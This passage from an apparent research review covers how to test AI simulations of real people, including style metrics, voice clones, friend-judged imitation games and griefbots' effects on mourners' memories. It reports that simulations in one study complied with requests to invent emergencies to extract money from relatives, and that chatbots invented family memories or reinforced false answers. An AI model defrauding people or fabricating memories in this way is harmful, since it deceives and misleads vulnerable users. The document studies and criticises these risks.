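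The models did worse at writing a reply than at choosing one. A GPT-5 judge chose the best model's reply over the same three wrong options only 38.7 per cent of the time, and it may have favoured that model, which was also a version of GPT-5. On 50 of the multiple-choice questions, three human annotators averaged 64 per cent and GPT-5 scored 60 per cent, but 50 questions are too few to show who is better.

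Across the benchmark, models did best on word choice and opinions, and worst on tone and on remembering details about the person. A simulation could therefore pick up Ruth's "love" and her biscuits but miss the dry way she delivers bad news, and counting her favourite words wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Models fine-tuned on novelists' books

Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment on novelists seems to contradict these results. Readers with creative writing training thought the fine-tuned models came closer to an author's style than human imitators did, and 516 college-educated general readers agreed by an even wider margin. An AI-writing detector flagged 97 per cent of the texts from prompted models but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned ones. Prompted texts contained more clichés, which partly explained why the trained readers disliked them. The researchers found no verbatim passages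 from the training books in the fine-tuned models' output, so copying does not explain the models' success.

The results differ partly because the studies used different standards. Chakrabarty and colleagues had readers choose between two imitations, so a model could win by coming closer to the novelist's style than another writer did. Gupta and Ishihara compared imitations with the target's own writing. A fine-tuned model might beat a talented imitator and still fail authorship verification, a test Chakrabarty and colleagues did not try.

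The two studies also differed in method and amount of text. Gupta and Ishihara gave their models about 2,100 words in a prompt. Judging by the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, their fine-tuning typically used about three million tokens per author, roughly a thousand times as much text. They gave their prompted models only 20 excerpts, so their comparison of prompting with fine-tuning changed both the method and the amount of text.

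The method probably matters more than the amount of text, at least once there is plenty of it. Adding more samples to the prompt barely helped Wang and colleagues' models, and imitations of novelists were no better when the novelist had written more. Fine-tuning also helped Guo and colleagues reproduce one volunteer's private messages. But these results don't establish the minimum amount of text needed, and few families have nearly as much as a novelist's complete works.

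Even when a model matches a writer's style, readers may value more than the style itself. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that when writers learned they had preferred the AI versions, many decided that the worth of writing lay in the process and intention behind it.

### Measuring Ruth's style

Ruth's niece cannot reuse the threshold of 0.265 unchanged, because LUAR distances depend on the kind and amount of text. In Sawant's data, different bloggers were 0.60 apart when the comparison used one post and 0.37 when it used five.

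For a baseline, she can join held-out texts that Ruth sent her into blocks of several hundred words and measure how far apart the blocks are in style. She can then measure how far Ruth's blocks are from blocks of the two depot friends' writing. Finally, she makes blocks of the same length from the simulation's replies and compares them with Ruth's and the friends' blocks. Suppose the simulation's blocks are 0.50 from Ruth's and 0.54 from each friend's, while Ruth's and her friends' are 0.37 apart. The simulation has picked up some of Ruth's style, but it still writes more like a machine than like Ruth or her friends.

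Cleaning the messages can distort the result. Zeng and Nini removed emoji and shortened stretched words before testing, but the niece may recognise the writer by a row of hearts or a "noooo". She should still make apostrophes uniform, because whether they are curly or straight depends more on the software than on the writer. Several contractions appear twice in Gupta and Ishihara's list of the words that best separated human and machine writers, probably because some texts had curly apostrophes and others straight ones.

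### Cloned spoken voices

Copying the sound of someone's speech is a separate task. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. The speakers were 100 American public figures. Listeners said yes for 69 per cent of pairs with two real recordings of one person, 59 per cent of pairs with a real recording and a clone, and 26 per cent of pairs with real recordings of two similar people. The clones came fairly close to the real recordings by this measure. But most judgements came from listeners who could not name the speaker, and Peter's widow, Nora, might notice flaws they missed.

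A voice clone may lose the speaker's accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) played clones of 40 Mandarin speakers to 67 listeners. The listeners thought clones of heavily accented speakers sounded less like the originals than clones of standard speakers did. They also found clones easier to understand than the originals, especially when the speaker had a strong accent, so the software may have been smoothing the accents away. Speaker-recognition software did not detect the greater loss of likeness once the researchers allowed for how much each person's speech normally varied. If Peter had a strong regional accent, someone who knew him should listen to the clone, whatever score the software gives it.

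A convincing voice clone creates a further risk because people treat a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking. Nora might recognise Peter from his first word and hear everything that follows as his opinion, but the cloning software will read out any sentence, whether or not he would have said it. Neither listening study measured whether a cloned voice makes people more willing to believe the words. A builder could test this by giving a consenting friend of Peter's some replies as text and others as audio, chosen at random, and asking how likely Peter would have been to say each one. Some of the replies should contradict his records. If the friend accepts more of those as audio than as text, the voice is making false replies more believable.

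## Tests judged by people who know the person

Style measures use only Ruth's sentences. Her friends can also use what they remember of her history, her temper and what she laughs at to decide whether a message came from her. Several research teams have therefore asked people who know the target to be the judges.

### Ten questions for Daniel Dennett

An early experiment used readers of a philosopher's work as judges instead of his friends. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his writing on consciousness. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four of the model's answers to each without selecting the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

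The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80. An expert who recognised his answer to 39 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same as these experts did. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48 per cent. Another 98 ordinary participants, who only had to say which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than guessing.

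Experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own on two of the ten questions. Yet some of the model's answers expressed views he would not endorse. Even people who knew his arguments well could not reliably distinguish his actual views from answers that only sounded like him.

The judges read finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions. The researchers did not consider this a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine by text and tries to tell them apart.

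### Designing a test with live conversation

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 live games in which a judge chatted with a stranger and a machine side by side, then chose which one was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. This character was invented, so judges did not have to recognise a particular person. Tests of a simulated person use the same format, but they need different rules and judges who know that person.

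| | Jones and Bergen | *IMPersona* | *Who are you?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Strangers | People who knew the target | Friends of the target |
| Chat partners | A person and a machine at once | The target or a simulation, one at a time | Two at once, in a shared chat |
| Time | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Topics | Free | A set prompt to start from | A set task, with no unrelated personal questions |
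| Delay before a machine's reply | Longer for longer messages | Based on the target's typing speed, plus random pauses | At least 10 seconds, then typing at 40 words a minute |

The choice of judge matters most. Strangers can tell only whether a reply is plausible, and in Guo and colleagues' study they preferred some generated replies to the real ones. Among people who know the target, closeness may matter less than how often they exchange texts. In *IMPersona*, judges who often texted the target were better at spotting the simulation, while friends and even siblings who seldom did so struggled. A cousin who has phoned Ruth every Sunday for thirty years but seldom texts her could be a poor judge of her messages.

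A judge who chats with one partner at a time has to compare that partner with Ruth from memory, and a suspicious judge might reject the real Ruth. With two partners, the judge can compare them directly and knows that exactly one is real. Jones and Bergen expected the two-partner test to be harder for a machine. Adding a human impersonator also shows whether the simulation imitates Ruth better than her friends could.

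If judges may ask anything, they can identify the model with one question about last year's birthday present. Banning such questions prevents this, but the test then no longer covers the target's memories. *IMPersona* used two sets of prompts to test memory separately from the rest of the imitation. One set needed hardly any personal knowledge, such as whether cereal is a soup, while the other covered things like a favourite holiday.

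Longer chats give a simulation more chances to slip. *Who are you?* limited its chats to ten minutes because judges in twenty-minute trial rounds consistently decided within ten. The study also had to disguise the speed of its system's replies. The system took about 25 seconds per turn, with almost no variation. People took a median of 26 seconds and a mean of 35, because they were sometimes much slower. The system's steady timing could have given it away, but no judge who suspected an AI mentioned it.

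Finally, a test needs to check that its judges can detect a poor imitation. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Judges chose it over the human in only 23 per cent of games, so they were evidently paying attention. For Ruth, the builder could include a deliberately poor simulation given only her age and former job. If her friends accept that one too, their approval of the full simulation is little evidence that it resembles her.

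### Three-minute chats with 12 targets

In *IMPersona*, 114 judges chatted with simulations of 12 people they knew, or with the people themselves. After three minutes, each judge said whether the partner was the real person. The judges knew what the study was about, and the researchers revealed the partner's identity after every chat. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties.

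Most of the simulations had a layered memory. A language model first summarised the target's conversations, then combined related summaries, and finally described patterns spanning several years, such as a period of competing in quizzes. During a chat, another model searched the broad patterns, opened the relevant ones to see the events beneath, and gave the simulation up to seven memories.

| Chat partner | Judges took it for the person |
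|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% |
| The same, on 4,000 examples | 35.1% |
| The same, on the largest set of examples, without the memory | 42.1% |
| The same, on the largest set, with the memory | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

Judges accepted the best simulation as the real person in 44.4 per cent of chats. They accepted the real person in only 70.5 per cent, so they took someone they knew for a machine in about three chats in ten. Combining the two figures gives a fairer summary of how well judges could tell them apart. If half of a judge's chats were with the target and half with the best simulation, the judge would be right in (70.5 + 55.6) / 2 = 63 per cent of them. Against the best prompted model, the figure would be 73 per cent.

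The memory's contribution is uncertain. The share of successful chats was 2.3 points higher with it, well within the margin of error. Judges rated the simulation as more human on personal topics when it had the memory, but slightly less human on general ones. The simulation sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong.

These models all date from 2024, and the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is probably the most outdated result. The prompted models saw a single sample of the target's chat, between 15 and 38 messages long, whereas the fine-tuned ones trained on up to several thousand exchanges. Judges often caught the prompted models because they sounded too enthusiastic and polished. A current model with a much longer prompt might do far better, so these figures are not a sound basis for choosing between the two methods today.

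Some of the clues that exposed the simulations had little to do with the target. Judges did well when they asked about something current, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was at that moment. But in Jones and Bergen's study, where the judges were strangers, asking about the weather helped little. The models in that study had recent news in their prompts, and a stranger can't check whether it is raining where the other person lives, though a friend often can. Ruth's niece already knows she is talking to a machine, so such questions don't help her judge whether it resembles Ruth.

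A simulation that convinces friends could also be used to defraud them. All the models in *IMPersona* eventually complied with scenarios such as inventing an emergency to get money from a relative, and fine-tuning cost less than five dollars in computing. Ruth's builder should restrict access to the test version as strictly as access to the finished one.

### Friends imitating friends

*Who are you?* describes the Personal Imitation Game, which adds a human impersonator. Two players, labelled X and Y, share a chat with a judge who knows them both. One player is the target and behaves naturally. The other imitates the target, and the judge has to say which is which.

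The researchers first had ten groups of three friends play three rounds each, so that everyone took every role. The groups discussed how to get a frightened baby elephant off a skyscraper roof, how to stop a runaway train, and how to deal with a bomb in a museum. If the judge guessed correctly, the judge and the target earned five dollars each. Otherwise, the impersonator earned ten.

Judges correctly identified their friend in 17 of the 30 rounds (57 per cent), a result that coin flips would often match. On average they were 80 per cent sure of their choice, and those who chose wrongly were still 72 per cent sure. Anyone testing a simulation should therefore be careful about relying on a friend's confidence that they recognise the person.

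Closeness may have both helped and hindered identification. The closest group never identified the target, while the two next closest groups always did. Close friends know what to look for, but they are also better at impersonating each other. With only three rounds per group, these extremes could easily be luck.

The low score also limits what the game can show about machines. If people can barely tell one friend from another over ten minutes of messages averaging seven words, a simulation does not have to be very good to pass the same test.

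### A system built from ten years of messages

The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author, a 29-year-old Indonesian man who had lived in the United States for 12 years. His archive held 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations, sent between 2013 and 2024 on six platforms. He had written 39 per cent of the messages. Almost two-thirds came from Facebook Messenger, and small numbers came from the dating apps Tinder and Hinge.

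The system used no fine-tuning. For every turn, software assembled a prompt of about 31,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

| Part of the prompt | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,500 |
| Topic, time left and the chat so far | 130 |
| Results of a 120-question personality test, put into words | 400 |
| The author's notes on his own writing style | 600 |
| An autobiography he wrote in an hour | 3,300 |
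| 50 passages retrieved from the archive | 25,000 |

The instructions told the model to imitate the author, stay on topic and invent no facts about him. They did not mention a judge, a rival or a game to win. The autobiography, style notes and personality scores each made up for a weakness in the archive. The autobiography supplied basic facts that people rarely state to friends who know them. The style notes explained "ok2", Indonesian slang that the model had been treating as a typing error. The personality scores seemed the least useful, and mainly offset the model's habitual politeness.

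The choice of messages also changed how early versions behaved. One that retrieved only from WhatsApp, where the author wrote to his family, was polite and reserved, while another that used only his Tinder messages flirted aggressively. The final system drew on all six platforms, so it had no particular way of talking to the friends who would judge it.

Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for between two and thirteen years, took part in pairs. They did not know that an AI was playing. In the first round, the system took the author's place, one friend imitated him, and the other judged which was the author. The judge picked the system over the friend in 7 of 10 games. The second round involved only humans, to help conceal the AI. In the third, the friends judged separately between the author and the system, and they chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

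The system fooled friends in 35 per cent of its games against the real author. Human impersonators succeeded 43 per cent of the time in the earlier study, but that study used different targets and judges.

Several features of the design make the results hard to interpret. The rounds came in the same order each time, so by the third round both friends had read the system's messages, and one of them had spent a round imitating the author. In the third round the author was also answering two chats at once, while each copy of the system handled only one. He had also helped to design the test, built the system and recruited his own friends. Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because the researchers destroyed the archive and Google has withdrawn the model.

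### What gave the system away

The system overdid the author's style more often than it missed it. Friends noticed that it used too many emoji and kept repeating the same two, a laughing face and a sweating one. It opened three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format. It also used "let's gooooo" too early, when the author tends to save it for the end of a conversation. These messages might have scored well on a count of his favourite phrases, but his friends also knew when he used them.

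The system was also too passive. One friend called the other players incompetent and got no reaction, although the author "would've pushed back". Another expected him to take more initiative with the plan. The system repeated points, gathered everyone's ideas into a tidy summary and dodged direct questions.

The system rarely made up facts, but it seldom used the true ones it had. One judge identified the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange and didn't respond to it. Another time it brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, which made a friend wonder whether the author had ever been to New York.

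Some of these faults may come from the prompt. Its instruction to stay on topic discourages both arguing and reminiscing. But the model repeated its own messages even though the prompt forbade it.

When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it, though the question itself may have prompted some of those answers. The other 14 had apparently mistaken the system's faults for a person's. Because the friends were not asked about AI until the end, the game is easier for a machine than the test in *IMPersona*, whose judges were looking for one.

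### How many rounds a test needs

If judges tossed a coin, they would produce a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 7 in 26 per cent of such experiments, and one at least as lopsided as 7 to 3 in 34 per cent. Neither result is good evidence that judges had a real preference. Nor does either result show that friends cannot tell the author from his simulation. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a lack of evidence for a difference is not evidence that there is none.

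Judges chose the author in 65 per cent of the twenty games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 43 to 82 per cent. Twenty games are therefore too few to tell whether the system is more convincing than the man himself or whether his friends would recognise him four times out of five.

The builder can work out beforehand how many rounds would be enough. Let *p*₀ be the rate expected from guessing and *p*₁ the true rate the test should be able to detect. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, gives

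*n* = [(*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

Here *z*₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and *z*₂ = 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For a true rate of 65 per cent against 50,

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.477) / 0.15]² ≈ 85.

With 20 rounds, the chance of detecting that difference is about one in four. The number of rounds needed grows quickly as the simulation improves. Detecting a true rate of 75 per cent takes about 29 rounds, and detecting 55 per cent takes about 780.

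To show that a simulation is nearly indistinguishable from the target, the builder needs an equivalence test. The builder first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, say ten percentage points either way. The test must then rule out both a rate of 60 per cent or more and a rate of 40 per cent or less. Even if judges were guessing, the builder would need roughly 210 rounds for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

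Judges may also miss real differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a judge might fail to tell two texts apart. The texts may contain nothing that distinguishes them, or the judge may overlook it. In the study, people and models explained short stories about deception and irony, and more than 3,800 people served as judges. They did only slightly better than chance at picking the human answer from a pair that included one by GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors sorted the same pairs correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5 was also much better at the task than people. So even if 210 rounds showed that Ruth's friends were guessing, the automatic style measures might still find a large gap.

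The niece can't recruit 85 friends. The only judges are the niece and the two women from the depot, and 85 ten-minute chats would take them 14 hours. A quicker test resembles the Dennett experiment. Ruth and the simulation each reply to the same 30 new messages. Each judge then sees the 30 pairs of replies and picks the one Ruth wrote in each pair, which gives 90 verdicts in an afternoon. These provide less evidence than 90 independent verdicts would, because one bad reply could identify the simulation to all three judges. The niece would also learn nothing about how the simulation handles a long conversation, where repetition and missed references show.

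The same format works for Peter, who can't join a chat. His friends could compare his held-out replies with generated ones, as long as they hadn't already seen the real ones.

### Values as a clue

In interviews after the human rounds of *Who are you?*, players rarely named values as a clue to who was who. They talked mostly about style and personality.

The topics gave them little reason to do otherwise. Nobody in the game wants the elephant to fall, and the rules discouraged the personal questions that might have led to a disagreement about money, religion or family. A system could have held the opposite of the author's views on all three without anyone finding out. Passing this test is evidence about voice and perhaps temperament, but almost none about values.

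The interviews are imperfect evidence because the researchers coded them together and didn't check whether they would have agreed independently. People may also not know what guided their choices. But Zhao and colleagues found that human judges' explanations matched the features that predicted their choices better than GPT-5's explanations did, which is some reason to believe the players' explanations.

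*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) found that digital twins used for dating and friendship matching could talk somewhat like their owners without sharing their judgement of other people. The researchers built twins of people who had taken part in several calls, let the twins of two people talk, and compared the outcome with how much the real pair had liked each other. Across 355 pairs, the twins' conversations helped to predict real liking beyond what questionnaires and past ratings could. But when the researchers asked the twins for their own verdicts, the twins could not yet reliably tell who had liked whom more.

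To test values separately from voice, the builder could show Ruth's friends pairs of replies that both sound like her but give opposite advice. For the niece's question about lending money, the two replies might be "Oh love. Give him the money and hide the good biscuits" and "Oh love. Not a penny. And hide the good biscuits". The friends would then have to think about what Ruth would do. The builder could write 30 such pairs on different conflicts and have Ruth privately mark the reply she would give in each.

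Ruth's own marks have to decide which reply is right, because her friends may be wrong. In the medical studies, relatives correctly predicted patients' choices only 68 per cent of the time. Suppose both women from the depot choose "Not a penny" because Ruth has complained about scroungers for forty years, but Ruth marks the other reply. A simulation that answered "Not a penny" would match her reputation instead of her choice, and the two women would probably still recognise it as Ruth.

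## What mourners' experience with griefbots shows

Ruth can correct her friends if they misjudge what she would say. Nobody can do that for a mourner using a griefbot, and the mourner often badly wants the griefbot to succeed. She may approve of a reply because it is like the person she lost, or because it is what she needed to hear.

### Recordings and new sentences

Some products only play back what the dead person recorded. HereAfter AI sells subscriptions to people who want to narrate their life stories and attach photographs (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026, *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*). Relatives later ask an avatar questions, and it retrieves the stored material. StoryFile does the same with video. Other products compose sentences the dead person never said.

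| Product | What it works from | What the mourner gets | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter AI | Stories and photographs the person recorded | The person's own recordings | "Interactive memory" |
| StoryFile | Answers the person gave on video | The person's own recordings | A conversation with the recorded person |
| Project December | A description and samples of writing | New sentences | To "simulate the dead" |
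| You, Only Virtual | Messages and recordings | New sentences | Never having to say goodbye |
| Doubao and other general chatbots | Whatever the user types or uploads | New sentences | Nothing about the dead |

You, Only Virtual grew out of a simulation that its founder, Justin Harrison, made of his mother. He built it over three years with her help and finished just as she died, according to The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot*. Mourners build their own griefbots on Doubao, a general assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, by writing a description of the person, supplying memories and sometimes adding a cloned voice.

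A recording can mislead as well. Suppose Peter had recorded how proud he was when his daughter qualified as a nurse. If Nora asks whether he was proud of her, the software might play that story because it is the closest match. The words are Peter's, but he was answering a different question. Showing the original question beside the recording would fix this, but a reply composed by software has no original question to show.

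In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) examined four similar services, including HereAfter AI and You, Only Virtual. They also talked to simulations of themselves, as Nieto McAvoy (2025) recounts in *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* People testing their own simulations can catch mistakes that a mourner would miss, because they know their own experiences and opinions.

### Twenty minutes in the first person and twenty in the third

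The 16 people in Manning and colleagues' study had each lost someone close, ten of them a grandparent. The deaths had occurred anywhere from less than a year to more than twenty years earlier. Before the session, participants described the person's character and way of talking in a short survey. The simulation used only this description and what the participant added at the start, not letters or messages.

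Participants typed into a Zoom chat. A researcher they had already met, whose camera was off, passed each message to GPT-4, checked the reply, made only light edits and pasted it back. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. Each participant spent about 20 minutes with a simulation that spoke as the dead person and about 20 with one that spoke about that person, in random order.

Most participants found the first-person version more believable and more moving, though the paper gives no count. One said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another recalled her grandmother's promise to visit her after death, and thanked the simulation for keeping it.

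One woman, however, preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating", and called the other "almost too real". Another thought the third-person narrator was more like her grandmother, who used to talk at people instead of with them. The researchers had not known this, so the likeness was accidental. One man disliked the third-person version because he regarded his grandfather's "representative" as a stranger.

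Small errors in wording did more damage than errors of fact. A simulation of one man's stepfather got the stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting he would never have used. The man could not get back into the conversation and concluded, "that's not him anymore". "Champ" and "sweetie" caused the same problem when the dead person had never said them. One grandmother would have said "mija", a Spanish endearment meaning "my daughter", but not the other Spanish phrases the simulation added. Her granddaughter noticed and carried on anyway. Another participant complained that the replies were long and dry, more like email than texting.

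Participants cared most that a reply felt right, but a reply can feel right without containing anything specific to the dead person. A GPT-4 simulation of a dead family friend produced the question, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" The participant was struck by this and wondered where it had come from. The question would suit almost anyone who looks after other people, and GPT-4 needed very little information about the friend to write it.

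People readily take general remarks as personal. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch but told them that each sketch was individual. On average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. A mourner is even more likely to make this mistake, because she supplied the description of the person herself and will recognise it in the griefbot's replies.

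The study is therefore better evidence about what breaks the effect than about how close the simulations came. Participants rejected phrases the model had supplied unprompted, which shows they were listening critically. However, the reporting is sometimes careless. The woman who spoke of closure is described as talking to her grandmother in one part of the paper, her mother in another and her sister in a third.

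Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) summarised the results as positive. That is fair for a single session, but several participants worried about the effects of continuing. One man thought he might grow fonder of the technology over months and dislike the person he became. More often, participants worried about somebody else, such as a brother who might never stop asking the simulation why his relative had died.

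### Months of use in China

In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used griefbots for between one month and two years. Half had used theirs for six months or less. Seventeen used Doubao, alone or with another service. Thirteen had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. The other six had simulated a boyfriend, a brother, an uncle, a friend, a teacher and a celebrity.

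The mourners began by deciding what to leave out. One woman gave the chatbot Doubao her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but nothing that might shame the family. She was protecting her grandmother's privacy, as many people would, but this meant the simulation could not draw on anything discreditable. Language models already tend to make flawed people seem nicer, and omissions like hers add to that effect.

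When a simulation got something wrong, users usually continued the conversation. One woman told the simulation of her father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Others gently interrupted and moved on. Such corrections can themselves cause drift. When one man's simulation of his uncle kept forgetting things, he attributed it to his uncle's age. Explanations like that make it almost impossible for a simulation to fail, because users can treat even its forgetting as true to the person.

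Users also came to remember the dead more kindly. The woman who had corrected her father's simulation said she would gradually forget how stern and stubborn he had been, because she did not want him to become like that. Another user said that chatting with the simulation had deepened her vague memories of her grandmother. Li and Lan point out that the software keeps returning whatever the user put in, so users practice recalling those memories and not the ones they left out.

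Factual errors mattered more to these users than to Manning and colleagues' participants. An illogical answer, or one that contradicted a real memory, could immediately remind the user that she was talking to software. This difference may be because these users talked to their simulations for longer. In a first chat of 20 minutes, a simulation has few chances to contradict what the mourner knows, and she has no earlier chats to compare it with.

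The sample leaves out people who disliked griefbots and gave up quickly, because Li and Lan required at least a month of use. They also recruited through social media groups where people discuss digital mourning, and they acknowledge that this may explain the generally positive views. The study can show how committed users behave but not how common they are.

### The scarf

One of these users, a 29-year-old woman, showed an old photograph to the simulation of her maternal grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy and that, when it told her to wear her scarf, she had refused and wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead.

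She could not remember this, and told Li and Lan that she had begun to wonder whether she had forgotten a real event, "or did the agent invent it?" She could not ask her grandmother, who was dead, and she had no other way to find out.

The model almost certainly invented the story, unless the woman had once entered it and forgotten. Li and Lan don't describe the photograph, so readers can't tell whether it showed a scarf or a windy day. Either way, the reply imitates a family memory very well. A grandmother who fusses about the cold and a child who jokes about it would fit thousands of families.

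The case is inconclusive. The woman did not come to believe in the windy day. She noticed that she had no memory of it and reasonably suspected the software. Li and Lan interviewed her once and did not test her memory before or afterwards, so nobody knows whether she later came to remember the scarf as real. Still, it is troubling that she could no longer tell whether the day had happened, even though she had no memory of it.

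### Ward's argument about distorted memory

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, published in Philosophy & Technology on 3 November 2026. A simulation misrepresents the dead person, and the mourner absorbs the misrepresentation into her memory, where it may crowd out what she remembered before. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes the paper in detail.

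Ward's explanation begins with the different origins of a simulation's replies. One may echo a message the person wrote, another may extrapolate from their views, and a third may have no basis. The mourner sees them all in the same style, on the same screen and apparently from the same speaker. Ward calls this "boundary conflation".

She compares it to reading a biography of an author you know well. Most of the book matches what you know, so you also believe the parts that are new to you, and you couldn't tell from the text if a few of them were made up. Similarly, a grandmother's real turns of phrase make an invented windy day more believable. A simulation with an excellent voice and poor facts could therefore do more harm than one that gets both wrong.

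Checking is also harder because people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, and to trust a source that responds to them more than one that doesn't. Grief can also impair thinking. Unlike a photograph, a simulation produces new claims about the person. A mourner may only want to feel close to her father, not to get information, but if she asks the simulation about today's news, she will come away with a belief about what he would have thought.

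Experiments that did not involve griefbots support part of this argument. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned them about it. Five of the questions were misleading. One group answered them in a chat with a language model, which agreed with mistaken answers and elaborated on them. This group formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group that got no misleading questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the misleading questions in a survey. A week later, the chat group still had about as many false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports later work by the same researchers, in which slipping small amounts of misinformation into a conversation was enough to produce false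 memories.

Those researchers deliberately misled people about something they had just watched, whereas a griefbot's inventions are unintended and concern someone the mourner has known for years. Knowing the person well might help her reject details that are out of character, but the scarf was in character. Childhood events are also hazier than a video watched ten minutes ago, so she may be easier to mislead about them. None of the experiments used griefbots or measured a mourner's memories, so the size of the effect is unknown.

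### Memory without machines

Critics can answer that people distort their memories of the dead even without griefbots. Pillay, in *The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative*, quotes someone whose grandfather constantly yelled at his wife but became "the most wonderful man in the world" after he died. Ward accepts that human memory is always partly reconstructed, and that imagining a dead parent's reaction or hearing a sister's version of a story can change it too.

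Some philosophers even see benefits in the process. Lisa Bortolotti and a co-author argue in *Epistemic Innocence and Memory Distortion* that the mental processes behind some false memories also help people gain true beliefs and knowledge. Pii Telakivi suggests treating conversational AI as a "quasi-social" partner in shared remembering, somewhat as a sister might be.

If Nora's sister Joan tells her a story about Peter, Joan was either there or heard it from someone who was. She can say how sure she is, and Nora can check the story with their cousin. Relying on other people's accounts usually improves memory because other people usually have some evidence. But the simulated grandmother had no evidence for the scarf. The benefits Bortolotti describes depend on the information people receive, so they give little reason to welcome a source that makes things up.

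The critics' other argument, that the comfort is real even when the words are not, is stronger. One of Li and Lan's participants had thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that it might be better if her grandmother died, and she later felt guilty about this. Talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, and she said she felt better although "I know it is not real". Because she gained relief without acquiring a false belief, Ward's argument gives her no reason to stop. It would if she began to cite the forgiveness as something her grandmother had said.

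Ward also says that the distortion depends on how companies design their products. HereAfter AI avoids most of it by playing recordings. A simulation that composes replies could label each one according to how well the records support it. The accurate label for the scarf would have been "guess". Some mourners would hate this, because a label during a tender conversation breaks the illusion just as the wrong endearment does. A builder could instead put the labels in a transcript for the mourner to read afterwards.

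As a simpler precaution, Nora can write down what she remembers about Peter, including his faults, before her first chat with the simulation of him. She can date the record and keep it away from the simulation. If a year later she recalls a windy day and a scarf, she can check whether she wrote about them. A missing entry would be a reason to doubt the memory, but not proof that it is false, since nobody can write down a whole marriage.

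### Evidence on grief itself

Comfort during a chat doesn't show that a mourner will be better off a year later. Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, argues that griefbots can harm the bereaved by interfering with grieving, which takes time. In her account, the dead person seems both present and absent to the bereaved, who are torn between acknowledging the loss and denying it. A simulation that always answers could keep them in that state. Rebecca Nolan's loss of her inner conversation with her father is a different harm, and few people would have predicted it.

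The earliest detailed interviews were more encouraging. In *The “Conversation” about Loss*, Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots at different stages of grief. Some used them to simulate the dead person, while others used them as a listener, a friend, a romantic partner or an emotional coach. Comfort is therefore not a reliable sign of fidelity, because a chatbot that only listens can console people without resembling anyone they have lost.

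Griefbots may help because they give mourners somewhere to talk. One of Li and Lan's participants had told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied that what was done was done. With a chatbot, mourners can return to the subject as often as they like. If this availability is the main benefit, a sympathetic chatbot that doesn't imitate anyone might help as much as a griefbot, with less risk to the mourner's memory of the person who died.

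A controlled trial could test how griefbots affect mourners. Researchers have already run one on My Grief, a self-help app for bereaved parents, and found that it reduced symptoms of prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress in the short term. *A 1‐year follow‐up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief* (Eisma, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) then tracked outcomes over 12 months among people who had access to the app. My Grief does not imitate the dead, so these results are not evidence about griefbots, but they show that such studies are feasible.

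There seems to be no comparable trial of a griefbot. Li and Lan wrote in 2026 that the long-term clinical effects were still unclear. Their participants reported relief, but this doesn't show that griefbots caused it, because grief usually eases with time and they might have felt better anyway. A useful trial would randomly assign willing mourners to a griefbot, a chatbot that only listens, or neither, and measure their grief over the following year. It should also record who stops using the griefbot and why.

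### How much approval is worth

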